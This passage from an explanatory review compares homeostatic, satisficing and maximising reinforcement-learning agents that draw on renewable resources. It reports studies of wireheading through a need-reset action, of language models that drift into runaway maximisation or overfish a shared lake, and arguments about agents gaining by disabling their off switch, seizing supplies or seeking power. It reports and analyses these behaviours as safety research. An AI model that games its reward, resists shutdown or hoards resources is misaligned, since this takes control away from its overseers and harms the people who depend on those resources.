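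But an undiscounted agent also has no incentive to eat sooner. It earns 100 whether it eats immediately or starves for a thousand steps first, as long as it ends at its set point. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to adding up the climbs and descents of a walk. The total depends only on where the walk starts and ends, even if the route crosses a mountain.

With discounting, the terms no longer cancel completely. If the drive stays bounded and the agent never stops, the return is

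D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The maximum return is still D₀, but every step spent away from the set point now lowers the return. At γ = 0.9, an agent that goes from 0 to 10 units of energy in its first step gets a return of 100. If it does so ten steps later, it gets about 35.

### Maximising reward and minimising deviation

Because the agent can't change D₀ and 1 − γ is positive, the policy that maximises the return also minimises the discounted sum of drives. Keramati and Gutkin proved this equivalence for γ below 1 and for paths that end at the set point. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) gives a continuous version, in which the return equals the current drive plus ln γ times the discounted integral of future drives. Since ln γ is negative, smaller deviations from the set point again give a higher return.

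If an episode ends away from the set point, the last drive D_T lowers the return by γ^(T−1)D_T, the same amount as staying at that drive for ever. An agent that dies of hunger therefore loses as much as one that stays equally hungry for ever, so the designer doesn't need a separate penalty for death unless the drive at death is lower than the drive the agent would face by living on. In that case, dying early gives a higher return.

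Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that the homeostatic reward resembles the potentials that Ng, Harada and Russell used to speed up learning. With −D as the potential, Ng, Harada and Russell's method would give a reward of D_t − γD_{t+1}. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, from a given starting state, such rewards add the same constant to the return of every policy, so on their own they would give the agent no reason to eat. The homeostatic reward leaves out the γ, which adds a penalty of (1 − γ)D_{t+1} at each step, and all of the incentive to eat comes from that penalty.

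The equivalence has limits in practice. The agent minimises a discounted sum, so an impatient agent gives little weight to hunger in the distant future. The agent also has to judge correctly how much a meal will help. Keramati and Gutkin attribute animals' liking for saccharine, which has no calories, to overestimating this benefit.

Minimising deviation can even conflict with staying alive. The bird that needs 25 seeds from its last four visits finds 20 on average, whether it chooses the steady patch or the variable one. If its drive is its squared distance from 25 seeds at dusk, the steady patch gives a drive of exactly 25, and any gamble gives a higher drive on average. A bird that minimises its average drive therefore chooses the steady patch and certainly dies, although it might have survived by gambling.

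### Does a satiable agent spare its pool?

In Keramati and Gutkin's basic model, the internal state changes only when the agent acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that such an agent has to reach its set point only once and can then do nothing forever. It would take a limited amount from a pool and leave the rest. Laurencon and colleagues gave their agent a body whose internal state keeps changing even when the agent does nothing, so the agent has to keep acting to stay at its set point. The effect on the pool then depends on how much the agent needs per step.

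The 100-unit pool with A = 1.25 can supply 20 units per step forever. Suppose an agent needs a fixed amount per step and cannot store a surplus or carry over a shortfall. After each meal, its drive is the squared difference between what it needed and what it took.

An agent that needs 15 units takes 15 from a pool of 100, and the remaining 85 grow back to 100. Its drive is zero, the lowest possible, each time it has taken its 15 units, so no other policy is better at any discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.7 and a reward for each unit taken would empty the same pool in one step. Here satiation protects the pool even if the agent can't plan ahead.

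If the agent needs 25 units at each step and takes that much while it can, the pool falls from 100 to 94, 86, 76, 64, 49, 30 and then 6. The agent meets its need for seven steps, gets about 6 units at the eighth and nothing after that. Satiation doesn't prevent this depletion because the agent never takes more than it needs.

An agent that looks ahead could take 20 units at every step and stay 5 units short of its need. Taking slightly more would reduce its drive by about 10 per extra unit, but each extra unit leaves 1.25 fewer in the pool at the next step, and losing those raises the drive by about 12.5. At γ = 0.9, that later loss is discounted to 11.25, which is more than the gain, so the agent continues to take 20. At γ = 0.7, it is discounted to 8.75, so the agent takes more and gradually runs the pool down. The threshold is again γA = 1. A satiable agent acts like a maximising one with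 diminishing returns as long as its need exceeds what the pool can sustain.

An agent with a modest need can still deplete the pool. Taking 15 units per step is sustainable only if the pool holds at least 75. If the pool starts at 70, an agent that takes 15 units every step will nearly empty it in 12 steps. Taking only 10 units at the first step would have brought the pool back to 75.

In these cases, the drive doesn't rise as the resource runs down. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents that began 30 units away from their set point and could move one unit at a time. Over 1,500 trials, none of them got further than 61 units away, because each step outwards gave a negative reward, which made the agent less likely to repeat it. An agent that needs 25 units a step can't learn gradually like this on its first run through the pool, because its drive is zero for seven steps and then jumps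 to about 369, when there is nothing left to save.

A small extra reward for consumption can also undo the protection. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus T for tasty food to the reduction in drive. When the drive is a squared distance, this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. In the pool, an agent with γ = 0.7 and a need of 15 would start aiming for more than 20 units a step if it received a bonus of more than 3 for each unit taken. The bonus has such a strong effect because it can accumulate indefinitely, whereas the total relief from hunger can't exceed D₀.

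### Making the pool part of the drive

These drives don't represent the pool itself. The agent that needs 15 units keeps the pool full only because it needs so little. If it could get 15 units elsewhere, it would lose nothing by letting the pool run out.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) studied a similar gap between two agents, one of which could either eat or pass food to a partner that had no other source. When the agent's drive covered only its own energy, it rarely passed any food, and letting it observe the partner's energy made little difference. When half of the partner's drive was added to its own, it learned to feed the partner, and both stayed alive much longer. Similarly, showing an agent the level of its pool may help it plan its own meals, but gives it no reason to protect a pool it doesn't need.

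For the agent that needs 25 units, a designer could use

D = (25 − amount taken)² + w(80 − escapement)²

where w is the weight on the pool. Suppose the agent cares only about the drive immediately after its meal (γ = 0). With w = 0.5, it lets the pool fall to 75 units and then keeps it there, taking 15 and leaving 60. If w is below about 0.31, the agent still empties the pool. Even with w = 0.5 the result is poor for both, since the agent stays 10 units short in a pool that could have supplied 20 if it had held back at the start. The designer also had to know that 80 was the right escapement.

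### Relieving the need without doing the task

Because the return has a ceiling, an agent seems to have little to gain from cheating. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this keeps a trained agent on task in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and in KeyCorridor it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The reward for succeeding was close to 1 if the agent was quick and fell towards 0.1 near the time limit.

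Metoyer added three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need ranged from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and grew over time. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75. As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent got reward for reducing the drive. In some runs, it could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using this action to get reward without doing anything useful is a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward channel.

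Because of the ceiling, an agent that never completes the task can earn at most 0.75, with or without the reset. Metoyer then searched 200 layouts of each world for successful routes and found one worth more than 0.75 in every layout, at every growth rate tested. When the reset was available, the best routes found used it once or twice and still completed the task, for a return of at least 1.46. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore have solved the task.

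Agents trained with the reset mostly didn't learn the task. Metoyer used PPO, the algorithm that also did poorly in the foraging and coin-toss experiments. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 training runs without the reset learned the task, but only 2 of 80 runs with it did. In KeyCorridor, all 20 runs without the reset learned the task, and none of the 20 with it did.

The failed agents' choices were close to random overall, rather than constant presses of the reset, although their reset use ranged from 6% to 27% of steps across settings, compared with 14% for a fully random agent. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. In a replay of the trained agents, their needs stayed low and they collected 93–96% of the maximum reward available from relieving those needs.

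Metoyer's untested explanation is that a random agent would press the reset about 91 times in a full-length episode, which would keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75. The agent then has little more to gain from reducing its needs, and the reward for reaching the goal is too rare for it to learn much from. If this is right, the ceiling removes the incentive to abandon the task but also lets an agent get nearly all the available relief without learning anything.

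The needs were useful until the agent could reset them. In DoorKey, with the standard version of PPO, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20 of 20, and adding the reset as well reduced it to 1 of 20. A charge for each press made the task learnable again:

| Charge per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
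| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

In a simplified grid, an optimal agent stops using the reset at a charge of about 0.011. This is between the charge that failed and the smallest one that worked, but Metoyer did not test any charges between those two.

Metoyer recorded 23 hypotheses before training, and 9 of them failed. One was that agents would keep pressing at a charge of 0.1 and that only 3 of 20 runs would solve the task. Several others concerned a different exploit, which Metoyer calls farming. In DoorKey, even without a reset, some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the need to pick up objects. This became more common as needs grew faster, reaching 18 of 20 runs at one of the faster rates. It was a poor way to earn reward, because the other two needs went unmet. Metoyer expected a formula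 based on growth rate, discounting and the size of the reward to predict farming, but it didn't. He also expected agents to farm less if they started near the goal early in training, but this made no difference. He expected farming in KeyCorridor too, but no agent was still doing it there at the end of training.

The study covers one learning algorithm and two simple tasks. Metoyer didn't vary how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal because the failed policies are nearly random. The search for successful routes came after the experiments and assumed full knowledge of each layout, while the agents saw only a small area around them. Still, the gap between 71 and 2 successful runs is too large to be chance, and it shows that a bounded reward doesn't by itself keep a learner on task.

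An agent that could reset its hunger signal to zero without eating would take nothing from the pool, and the pool would stay full. If its body still needed the food, the agent would starve even though its drive was zero.

### Satisficing

A satisficing agent looks for a good enough result. The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in 1956 as a way to choose when finding the best option is too difficult. In reinforcement learning, a designer can also make "good enough" the objective itself.

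*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) does this by giving the agent a running total, which it calls a stock. For a task such as collecting exactly three apples, the total starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, and the agent minimises its expected distance from zero. The same trained agent will collect two apples if the total starts at −2. To require a return G of at least g, the designer has the agent minimise

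expected value of max(0, g − G)

If the agent can be certain of reaching g, the minimum is zero and every policy that always reaches it is equally good.

This indifference is a weakness when the agent draws on a pool. Suppose an undiscounted agent has five steps to collect at least 100 units from the full pool with A = 1.25. It can take everything at once, or take 20 units at each step and let the pool grow back to 100 each time. Both plans score equally under the objective, so any small extra reward for speed would make the agent prefer to empty the pool.

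The same problem arises if the agent needs at least 15 units per step and its drive counts only shortfalls. If it also ignores the future, it has no reason to prefer taking 15 units to taking all 100. A drive that counts both shortfalls and excesses prevents this, but it rewards an overfed agent for getting rid of energy. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* includes the one-sided version because a sated animal wouldn't try to make itself hungry again.

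### An agent without a reward signal

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes an agent that preserves itself without receiving any reward. The agent's state includes quantities such as energy, which have upper and lower limits and their own rules for how they change. If the agent doesn't carry out suitable plans, it can get permanently stuck in a fatal state. For each plan, it predicts where it will end up, when it will arrive and what its internal state will be then.

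The agent chooses between plans by comparing how much each would increase its empowerment, a measure of its control over its future states. If each action has only one possible outcome, the agent's empowerment over a given number of steps is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it can reach. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) explains that this favours survival because a dead agent ends up in the same state whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero.

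Empowerment can also give an agent a reason to preserve a pool. Suppose the pool never refills and the agent takes whole units. From a level of 100, it can bring the pool to any of 101 levels in one step, which gives it about 6.7 bits of empowerment. At a level of 10 it has about 3.5 bits, and at zero it has none. An agent that maximised only its empowerment over the pool would therefore take nothing. If it also had to eat from the pool to survive, it would have to weigh the control it lost by eating against the control it would lose by starving.

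Ringstrom's agent has no reward signal, but it still maximises, because it picks the plan with the largest gain in empowerment. It has no set point for control, so it never has enough. A later paper, *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), argues that complicated reward functions don't explain why their goals are worth pursuing, and that empowerment can supply a reason. Ringstrom presents the self-preserving agent as a proof of principle. It shows that an agent can preserve itself without a reward signal, but it doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a reward can also express survival, as *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) concludes.

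## What trained agents do with resources that run out

An agent given the growth factor A and its own discount factor γ can calculate how much to leave in the pool. With A = 1.25 and γ = 0.9, it leaves 80 units of the 100-unit pool and takes the rest. A learning agent has to discover that amount by trial and error, which is much harder.

### Why restraint is hard to learn

An untrained agent uses up the pool by exploring. If it takes a random amount at each step, anywhere from nothing to everything, it leaves half on average, which grows by a quarter, so the pool shrinks to at most 62.5% of its previous level. After five steps, fewer than 10 units remain on average. From then on, the agent learns mostly about a nearly empty pool and can't find out what happens to a full one when it takes little.

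Exploration remains dangerous even after the agent has found the best policy. Q-learning is guaranteed to find that policy only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including taking everything. If the agent takes everything on 1% of steps and otherwise leaves 80 units, the pool lasts 100 steps on average. At γ = 0.9, this exploration lowers the expected return from a full pool only from 200 to about 191, so a designer who watched only the return would hardly notice that the agent was certain to empty the pool eventually.

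Researchers usually get round this by dividing training into episodes and refilling the pool at the start of each. That gives the agent more chances to learn, but it also hides what happens after the pool is exhausted. If each episode lasts five steps, an agent that takes all 100 units at the first step averages 20 units per step over its training, the same as an agent that takes 20 every time. With shorter episodes, the first agent averages more. If researchers then stop refilling the pool, that agent collects 100 units and then nothing.

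An agent that doesn't know about the resets may conclude that an empty pool refills by itself. At γ = 0.9, emptying a pool that is restored every five steps is worth about 244, compared with 200 for taking 20 units at every step. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, warn that an unannounced reset can make an exhausted resource reappear, so that a stable environment looks inconsistent. They accept that episodes make learning easier and more stable, but want researchers to test long-lived agents over one uninterrupted lifetime, where the consequences of earlier actions persist.

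The harm from overuse also arrives late. An agent that takes 25 units a step from the full pool runs short at the eighth step and gets nothing after that. Its running total is still higher than that of an agent taking 20 units a step until the tenth step, when it has 181 units and the other agent has 200. In the simplest form of Q-learning, the agent updates its estimate for each step from its estimate for the next, so the effect of the shortfall moves back only one step per run. The agent therefore needs seven more runs, each of which empties another pool, before the shortfall affects its estimate for a full pool.

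An agent that can't see the pool's level can't tell which situation it is learning about. It can take 20 units a step forever from a full pool, but from a pool of 70 units the same policy yields 20 units five times, then about 8, then nothing. If the agent keeps a single estimate for both situations, that estimate will be wrong for at least one of them.

### Harvesting a stock that the agent sees only roughly

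Hiding the stock level from an agent usually makes learning harder, but the harvesting agent that Barfuss and Mann studied in 2021 sometimes did better with a coarse view of its stock. The stock grew logistically and had between six and nine possible levels, depending on the version. At each step the agent could harvest nothing, a small amount (20% below the most the stock could regrow in one step) or a large amount (20% above it). Repeated large harvests therefore ran the stock down.

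The agent was trained to maximise its reward, which was the amount it harvested, discounted at γ = 0.9. It had no separate instruction to preserve the stock, but the reward penalised depletion by falling to a tenth of the usual amount if the stock was at its lowest level before or after a harvest.

Barfuss and Mann tested every way of merging neighbouring levels into a coarser view and compared each with an accurate view, starting from 100 random initial policies. Most of the coarse views sped up learning, typically by about 10%. A few coarse views of intermediate detail also raised the reward by about 1%, but most coarse views lowered it.

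David Blackwell's theorem that a rational decision maker can't gain from a less accurate view still holds, because it applies to an agent that makes the best use of its information. This agent was still learning and treated whatever it saw as the true state. Merging levels leaves it with fewer estimates to learn, which may explain some of the extra speed. It doesn't explain the higher rewards, and Barfuss and Mann found no obvious pattern in the views that produced them.

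The better coarse views made the agent behave as if it were more patient than its discount factor implied. To see how much patience could increase reward, Barfuss and Mann calculated the policy with the highest average reward. With six stock levels, that policy earned 25% more than the agent with the accurate view. In the other versions, it earned only 1.3% to 2.4% more. With six levels, the learning agent earned slightly more on average than the optimal policy at γ = 0.9, so its large shortfall came from discounting and not from a failure to learn.

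The experiment leaves out much of the danger in learning to conserve. Barfuss and Mann used equations for the average course of learning, which assume that the agent gathers unlimited experience before each policy change. The agent can also escape from every state in their environments. It could therefore overharvest as often as learning required, unlike the single agent that starved on its pasture.

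### Exploring with a supply that never refills

In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied agents whose exploration uses up something they can't replace within an episode. In one task, a car has to carry goods to the top of a hill and unload them there. The car isn't given the destination in advance, and every attempt to unload uses up goods. In other tasks, a robot has to reach an unknown place on limited electricity, and larger movements use more. All the agents were trained to maximise their return, so saving goods or electricity was useful only for completing the task.

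Wang and colleagues first tried PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, on the delivery car. They also tried a method that rewards surprise, meaning events that the agent's own model of the environment predicted badly. With all three, the car used up its goods low on the hill. By the time it got much higher, it had nothing left to unload, so it couldn't discover that unloading at the top was rewarded. The surprise method did better when the car started with more goods, but struggled to beat a random agent when goods were scarce.

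Their remedy is to make surprise worth less as the supply runs down. With K units at the start of an episode and k units left, the agent trains on

environmental reward + β × (k + α)/(K + α) × surprise

where β sets how strongly the agent explores and α sets how much the remaining supply matters. In the delivery tasks, α was a quarter of K. Surprise then counts in full when the car has all its goods, 60% when it has half of them and 20% when it has none. The agent can still explore after unloading, but it earns a larger bonus for exploring first.

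The clearest result came from a four-legged robot called an ant, which also had to deliver goods. With the new bonus, it reached an average return of 11.13 after 100,000 training steps. None of the six comparison methods got above 5.65, even after a million steps. One of them subtracted a penalty for each unit of resource used, but this apparently worked less well than exploring carefully.

Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of the bonus separately. The ant used up its goods quickly when the bonus was for surprise alone, and saved them without delivering when it was for the remaining supply alone. When the two were added as separate bonuses instead of multiplied, the ant struggled to beat random actions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the bonuses' very different scales. An added bonus for remaining goods has the same flaw as a reward for keeping a crop ripe, because the agent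 can collect it without delivering anything.

These agents learned when to spend a supply but not how to sustain one. Each new episode restored the full load, so the ant could waste thousands of loads while learning. The method also assumes that the agent knows how much it has left. A robot with a single battery and no resets would also need to avoid this early waste, which the bonus reduces but doesn't prevent.

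### Language models that start well and drift

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, describes small grid worlds that test restraint. In one of them, Food Sustainability, food grows back in random places, more slowly when little is left and not at all once none remains. No new food appears while the agent is eating, so the agent has to pause to let the supply recover.

In this world, the agent scores only by eating food, so it is trained to maximise what it eats and has to learn for itself that pausing raises its score. A related world, Food Homeostasis, also deducts points when the agent has eaten too little or too much. Pihlakas uses different layouts for training and testing, so an agent can't pass by memorising where the food is.

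*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests language models on these themes in simplified environments. The models had to sustain a renewable resource, hold one or more quantities near a target, or balance several goals with diminishing returns. Unlike the agent in Food Sustainability, they were given objectives that explicitly called for balance or restraint. They also received feedback on how they were doing on each objective.

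Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that the models often behaved well for many steps and clearly understood the task, but that failures reliably followed. Some models ignored their targets and increased a quantity without limit. Others pursued only one of the several goals they had to balance. Some fell into repeating patterns that copied their own earlier actions.

A short test would miss such a failure. In the 100-unit pool with A = 1.25, an agent that takes 15 units a step keeps the pool full. If it does so for 20 steps and then starts taking 25, it will run short eight steps later, which a 20-step test would not show.

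In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta set out to check whether runaway maximisation, a familiar worry about reinforcement-learning agents, also matters for language models. They argue that it does, and that the models weren't merely losing track of the conversation, because the errors systematically looked like those of a maximiser. Simple forgetting should produce errors in both directions, so this is a good reason to doubt it. But a model that copies its own recent actions could also turn one large take into a series of them without having any goal of maximising. The main failures the paper names are missed targets and neglected goals, so its evidence about renewable resources is weaker than its evidence about restraint in general.

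### Judging how much a task will cost

An agent also can't ration a supply unless it can estimate how much it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five language models, including GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and warehouse management. In the first three, the budget was tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the warehouse task, it was money, time and storage space.

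The models were not told to save. They first worked on each task without a budget limit, trying to complete it or, in the warehouse, to make as much cash as possible. Lin and colleagues then replayed each run, stopping after every turn to ask the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. The study therefore measures whether models can predict how much they will need, but not whether predicting it would lead them to use less.

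All five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it in all four environments. Success at a task correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with judging whether it was still feasible. In the search tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 75.8%, but the ranges it gave contained the true remaining cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

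Overly optimistic estimates were most harmful in runs that were going to fail. After 60% of the budget was gone, models still classified more than 70% of these runs as feasible. They mostly detected failure in the last fifth of the run. Suppose an agent has 100 units that never refill, and its task needs 140. If it always estimates that 30 more will be enough, it won't predict a shortfall until it has used more than 70. If it had detected the shortfall after 20 units, it could have kept the other 80 for something else.

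Stopping each run as soon as the model labelled it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, by ending runs that would have succeeded. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most tokens but had the highest false alarm rate, at 6.6%. The policy saved almost nothing in the search tasks, because runs usually ended before the model labelled them impossible. These figures leave out the tokens a model would use to assess at every turn whether the run could still succeed.

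Training quickly improved some of these judgements. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the box-pushing puzzles. Learning from example answers raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the cost was harder, and after further reinforcement learning only 47% of its ranges contained the true remaining cost, up from 10.5%. Reinforcement learning without the example answers failed completely, with the model either calling every task impossible or giving answers in an invalid format. When models trained on one task were tested on another, only 17% to 36% of the score carried over, so they had learned little about budgeting in general.

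### Failing to conserve and failing to coordinate

When several agents share a resource, it can run out because they don't understand how it grows or because they can't agree on how to divide it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests for both problems at once with a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a language model share a lake. As in Rehm's fishery, the fish left after each month's catch double, here up to a limit of 100 tons. Each month the models privately choose their catches and then discuss the results. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per model.

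Piatti and colleagues explained these rules in instructions worded to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation. They ran each model five times in each of three scenarios and counted a run as surviving if the resource lasted 12 months.

| Model | Runs that survived | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
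| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the worst results, because overfishing also leaves each agent with less. A group that empties the lake in the first month gets 20 tons per agent, while one that takes 50 tons a month gets 120 tons per agent over the year. All these models are now more than two years old, so their survival rates are a historical baseline and only weak evidence about current systems.

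Different kinds of failure can empty the lake and produce the same survival rate. Suppose all five agents agree to take 12 tons each and do so. They take 60 tons a month, so the lake falls from 100 tons to 80, then to 40, and is empty in the third month. The agents coordinated, but on a catch the lake can't support. Now suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The total is again 60 tons and the lake empties just as fast, but four of the agents knew the right amount and kept to it.

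Some of the evidence suggests that the models fail to conserve. Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch without any group interaction, and even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. The models also did better at fishing than at grazing sheep on a pasture or running factories that pollute a river. The growth rule and incentives were mathematically the same in all three scenarios, so differences in willingness to cooperate are unlikely to explain the gap. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder because the models have to track two quantities instead of one.

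Agents also did much better with help on the arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Groups then survived four months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units. They present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which agents ask what would happen if everyone did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the moral idea from that of the number.

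Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their choices. As evidence, they report that models that scored higher on four reasoning tests also sustained the resource for longer. The correlation was strongest for the test in which models chose a catch without interacting with a group. Since stronger models tend to do better at most tasks, these correlations don't show that any one skill was responsible.

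Coordination also mattered. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from talking, overuse of the resource rose by about 22%. In another test, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to settle into a sustainable pattern before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In some runs, the original group talked the newcomer into taking less.

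Agents can also overclaim, or request more than they need, when told to pursue a common aim. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) told agents to pursue either their own interest or everyone's total welfare. With the total-welfare instruction and no cap on requests, agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from 2025, reached 83% efficiency. A hidden cap raised this to 96% and cut the overclaiming ratio from 0.64 to 0.02. With a visible cap and a norm of requesting only what they needed, the agents didn't overclaim at all, but efficiency was slightly lower, at 93%. The paper treats these comparisons as descriptive because its authors chose them after seeing the data.

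## Whether a sustaining agent is safer than a maximising one

The language models that emptied the shared lake did damage by taking too much, and agents that sought only a limited amount might have done less. But an AI system that consumes very little can still be dangerous, for example if it resists shutdown or holds on to resources that people need. A goal that reduces one of these dangers may increase another.

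### The case for

The agent that needs 15 units a step from the 100-unit pool with A = 1.25 would consume no more if it had ten such pools. A maximising agent with a linear reward and γ = 0.9 would get a return of 2,000 from ten pools, compared with 200 from one. A bounded need limits consumption as long as the pool can meet that need.

The case also assumes that the agent protects what it depends on. An agent that will need 15 units tomorrow has a reason to leave enough in the pool today, and to stop others from emptying it. The agent needs some foresight to act on this reason, and no longer has the reason if it finds another supply.

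A satiable agent also gains little from extreme plans. Suppose its return can't exceed 100 and ordinary work brings it 95. Seizing control of its supply could bring the full 100, but there is a 10% chance that its operators would stop it and leave it with nothing. The expected return from seizure is therefore 90, so the agent keeps working. A maximising agent that could get 200 for certain from ordinary work, or a 90% chance of 2,000 from seizure, would attempt the seizure because its expected return is 1,800. This is a good argument for bounded goals, but it only holds if ordinary work goes well. If ordinary work brought the satiable agent 60, it would attempt the seizure too.

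O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, make a similar case from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. They start from Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only objective is to make paperclips, and which turns all available matter into them, including people. They blame optimisation for such outcomes and propose satisficing instead, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single objective to the extreme. A surplus on one threshold can't make up for a shortfall on another. Their model is Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", which sets a minimum for each human need and a maximum for each pressure on the environment. They find it harder to imagine a paperclip disaster from an AI tasked with keeping everyone inside the Doughnut than from one tasked with maximising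 GDP.

That argument relies on what people can imagine, and O'Neill and colleagues don't test it on a model or a trained agent. Their definition also rules out extremes from the start, so it can't show that an agent with thresholds would avoid them. But their version of satisficing sets upper limits as well as lower ones, which is an advantage over a goal of merely not running out.

### The case against

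The agent that needs 15 units a step doesn't need a second pool for food, but a second pool is useful as insurance. If disease has a 1% chance of destroying any one pool, and strikes each pool independently, a second pool reduces the chance of losing everything from 1% to 0.01%. Even though the agent needs only a fixed amount, its need for security is unbounded, because it can nearly always make a shortfall a little less likely.

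*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI could adopt self-preservation as a goal without anyone intending it. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an agent may try to preserve itself as a means to whatever else it pursues. It might then try to end its dependence on people to be sure they couldn't switch it off. The paper adds that some people may give an AI this goal on purpose, because they want a more human-like companion or would welcome the replacement of humanity. A designer who builds an agent to keep itself supplied for as long as possible has also given it this goal on purpose, though perhaps without thinking of it as self-preservation.

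Bengio and colleagues make a related argument about an agent that tampers with its own reward channel. Such an agent would have an incentive to preserve itself and gather power and resources, so that the maximum reward keeps coming. They apply this to maximising agents, but it also shows how a maximising agent can come to behave like a sustaining one. Once it receives the highest possible reward at every step, it can increase its return only by making the rewards last longer or arrive more reliably.

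The storage model shows how strong the incentive to avoid shutdown can become. As the agent gets better at not running out of the resource, shutdown by its operators makes up more of the remaining risk. With a 60% chance of a good step and a store of at most 20 units, the agent's expected life was 74,698 steps. If there is also a 0.1% chance at each step that its operators switch it off, its expected life falls to about 987 steps. Room for ten more units would then add about 13 steps, while disabling the switch would add more than 73,000.

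Some sustaining designs can remove an agent's incentive to avoid being switched off. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent is rewarded for relieving its hunger. At its set point it has no hunger left to relieve and could only become hungry again, so it loses nothing if its operators switch it off. A hungry agent would lose the reward for its next meal. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for each step it survives always loses by being switched off, however full its store is.

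### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a mathematical form to the claim that most goals favour staying in operation. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V*(s) is the best return the agent can get from s, and the average is over many possible reward functions. The formula leaves out the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either for ever, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

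The theorems are about what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function and considering every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if at least as many of these reshufflings favour it as favour the alternative.

For example, suppose an agent has to settle permanently in one of three states, one where it is switched off and two where it is running. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. The off state gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. Staying on is optimal more often because the agent is running in two of the three states, not because being off is bad in itself.

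Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, ending up in the larger set is at least as good under most reward functions. Since a switched-off agent can't reach any other outcome, optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown when they have several alternatives. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, staying alive is better under most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score. A separate result covers every discount factor, but requires symmetries that few environments have.

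Keeping options open can also protect a resource. Suppose the pool never refills, the agent takes whole units, and the reward depends only on the pool's level, with a different reward for each of the 101 levels. An agent that maximises its average reward goes to the best level and stays there. Of all the ways of assigning these rewards to the levels, only one in 101 makes the empty pool the best level. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that would lose options by breaking a vase in the room.

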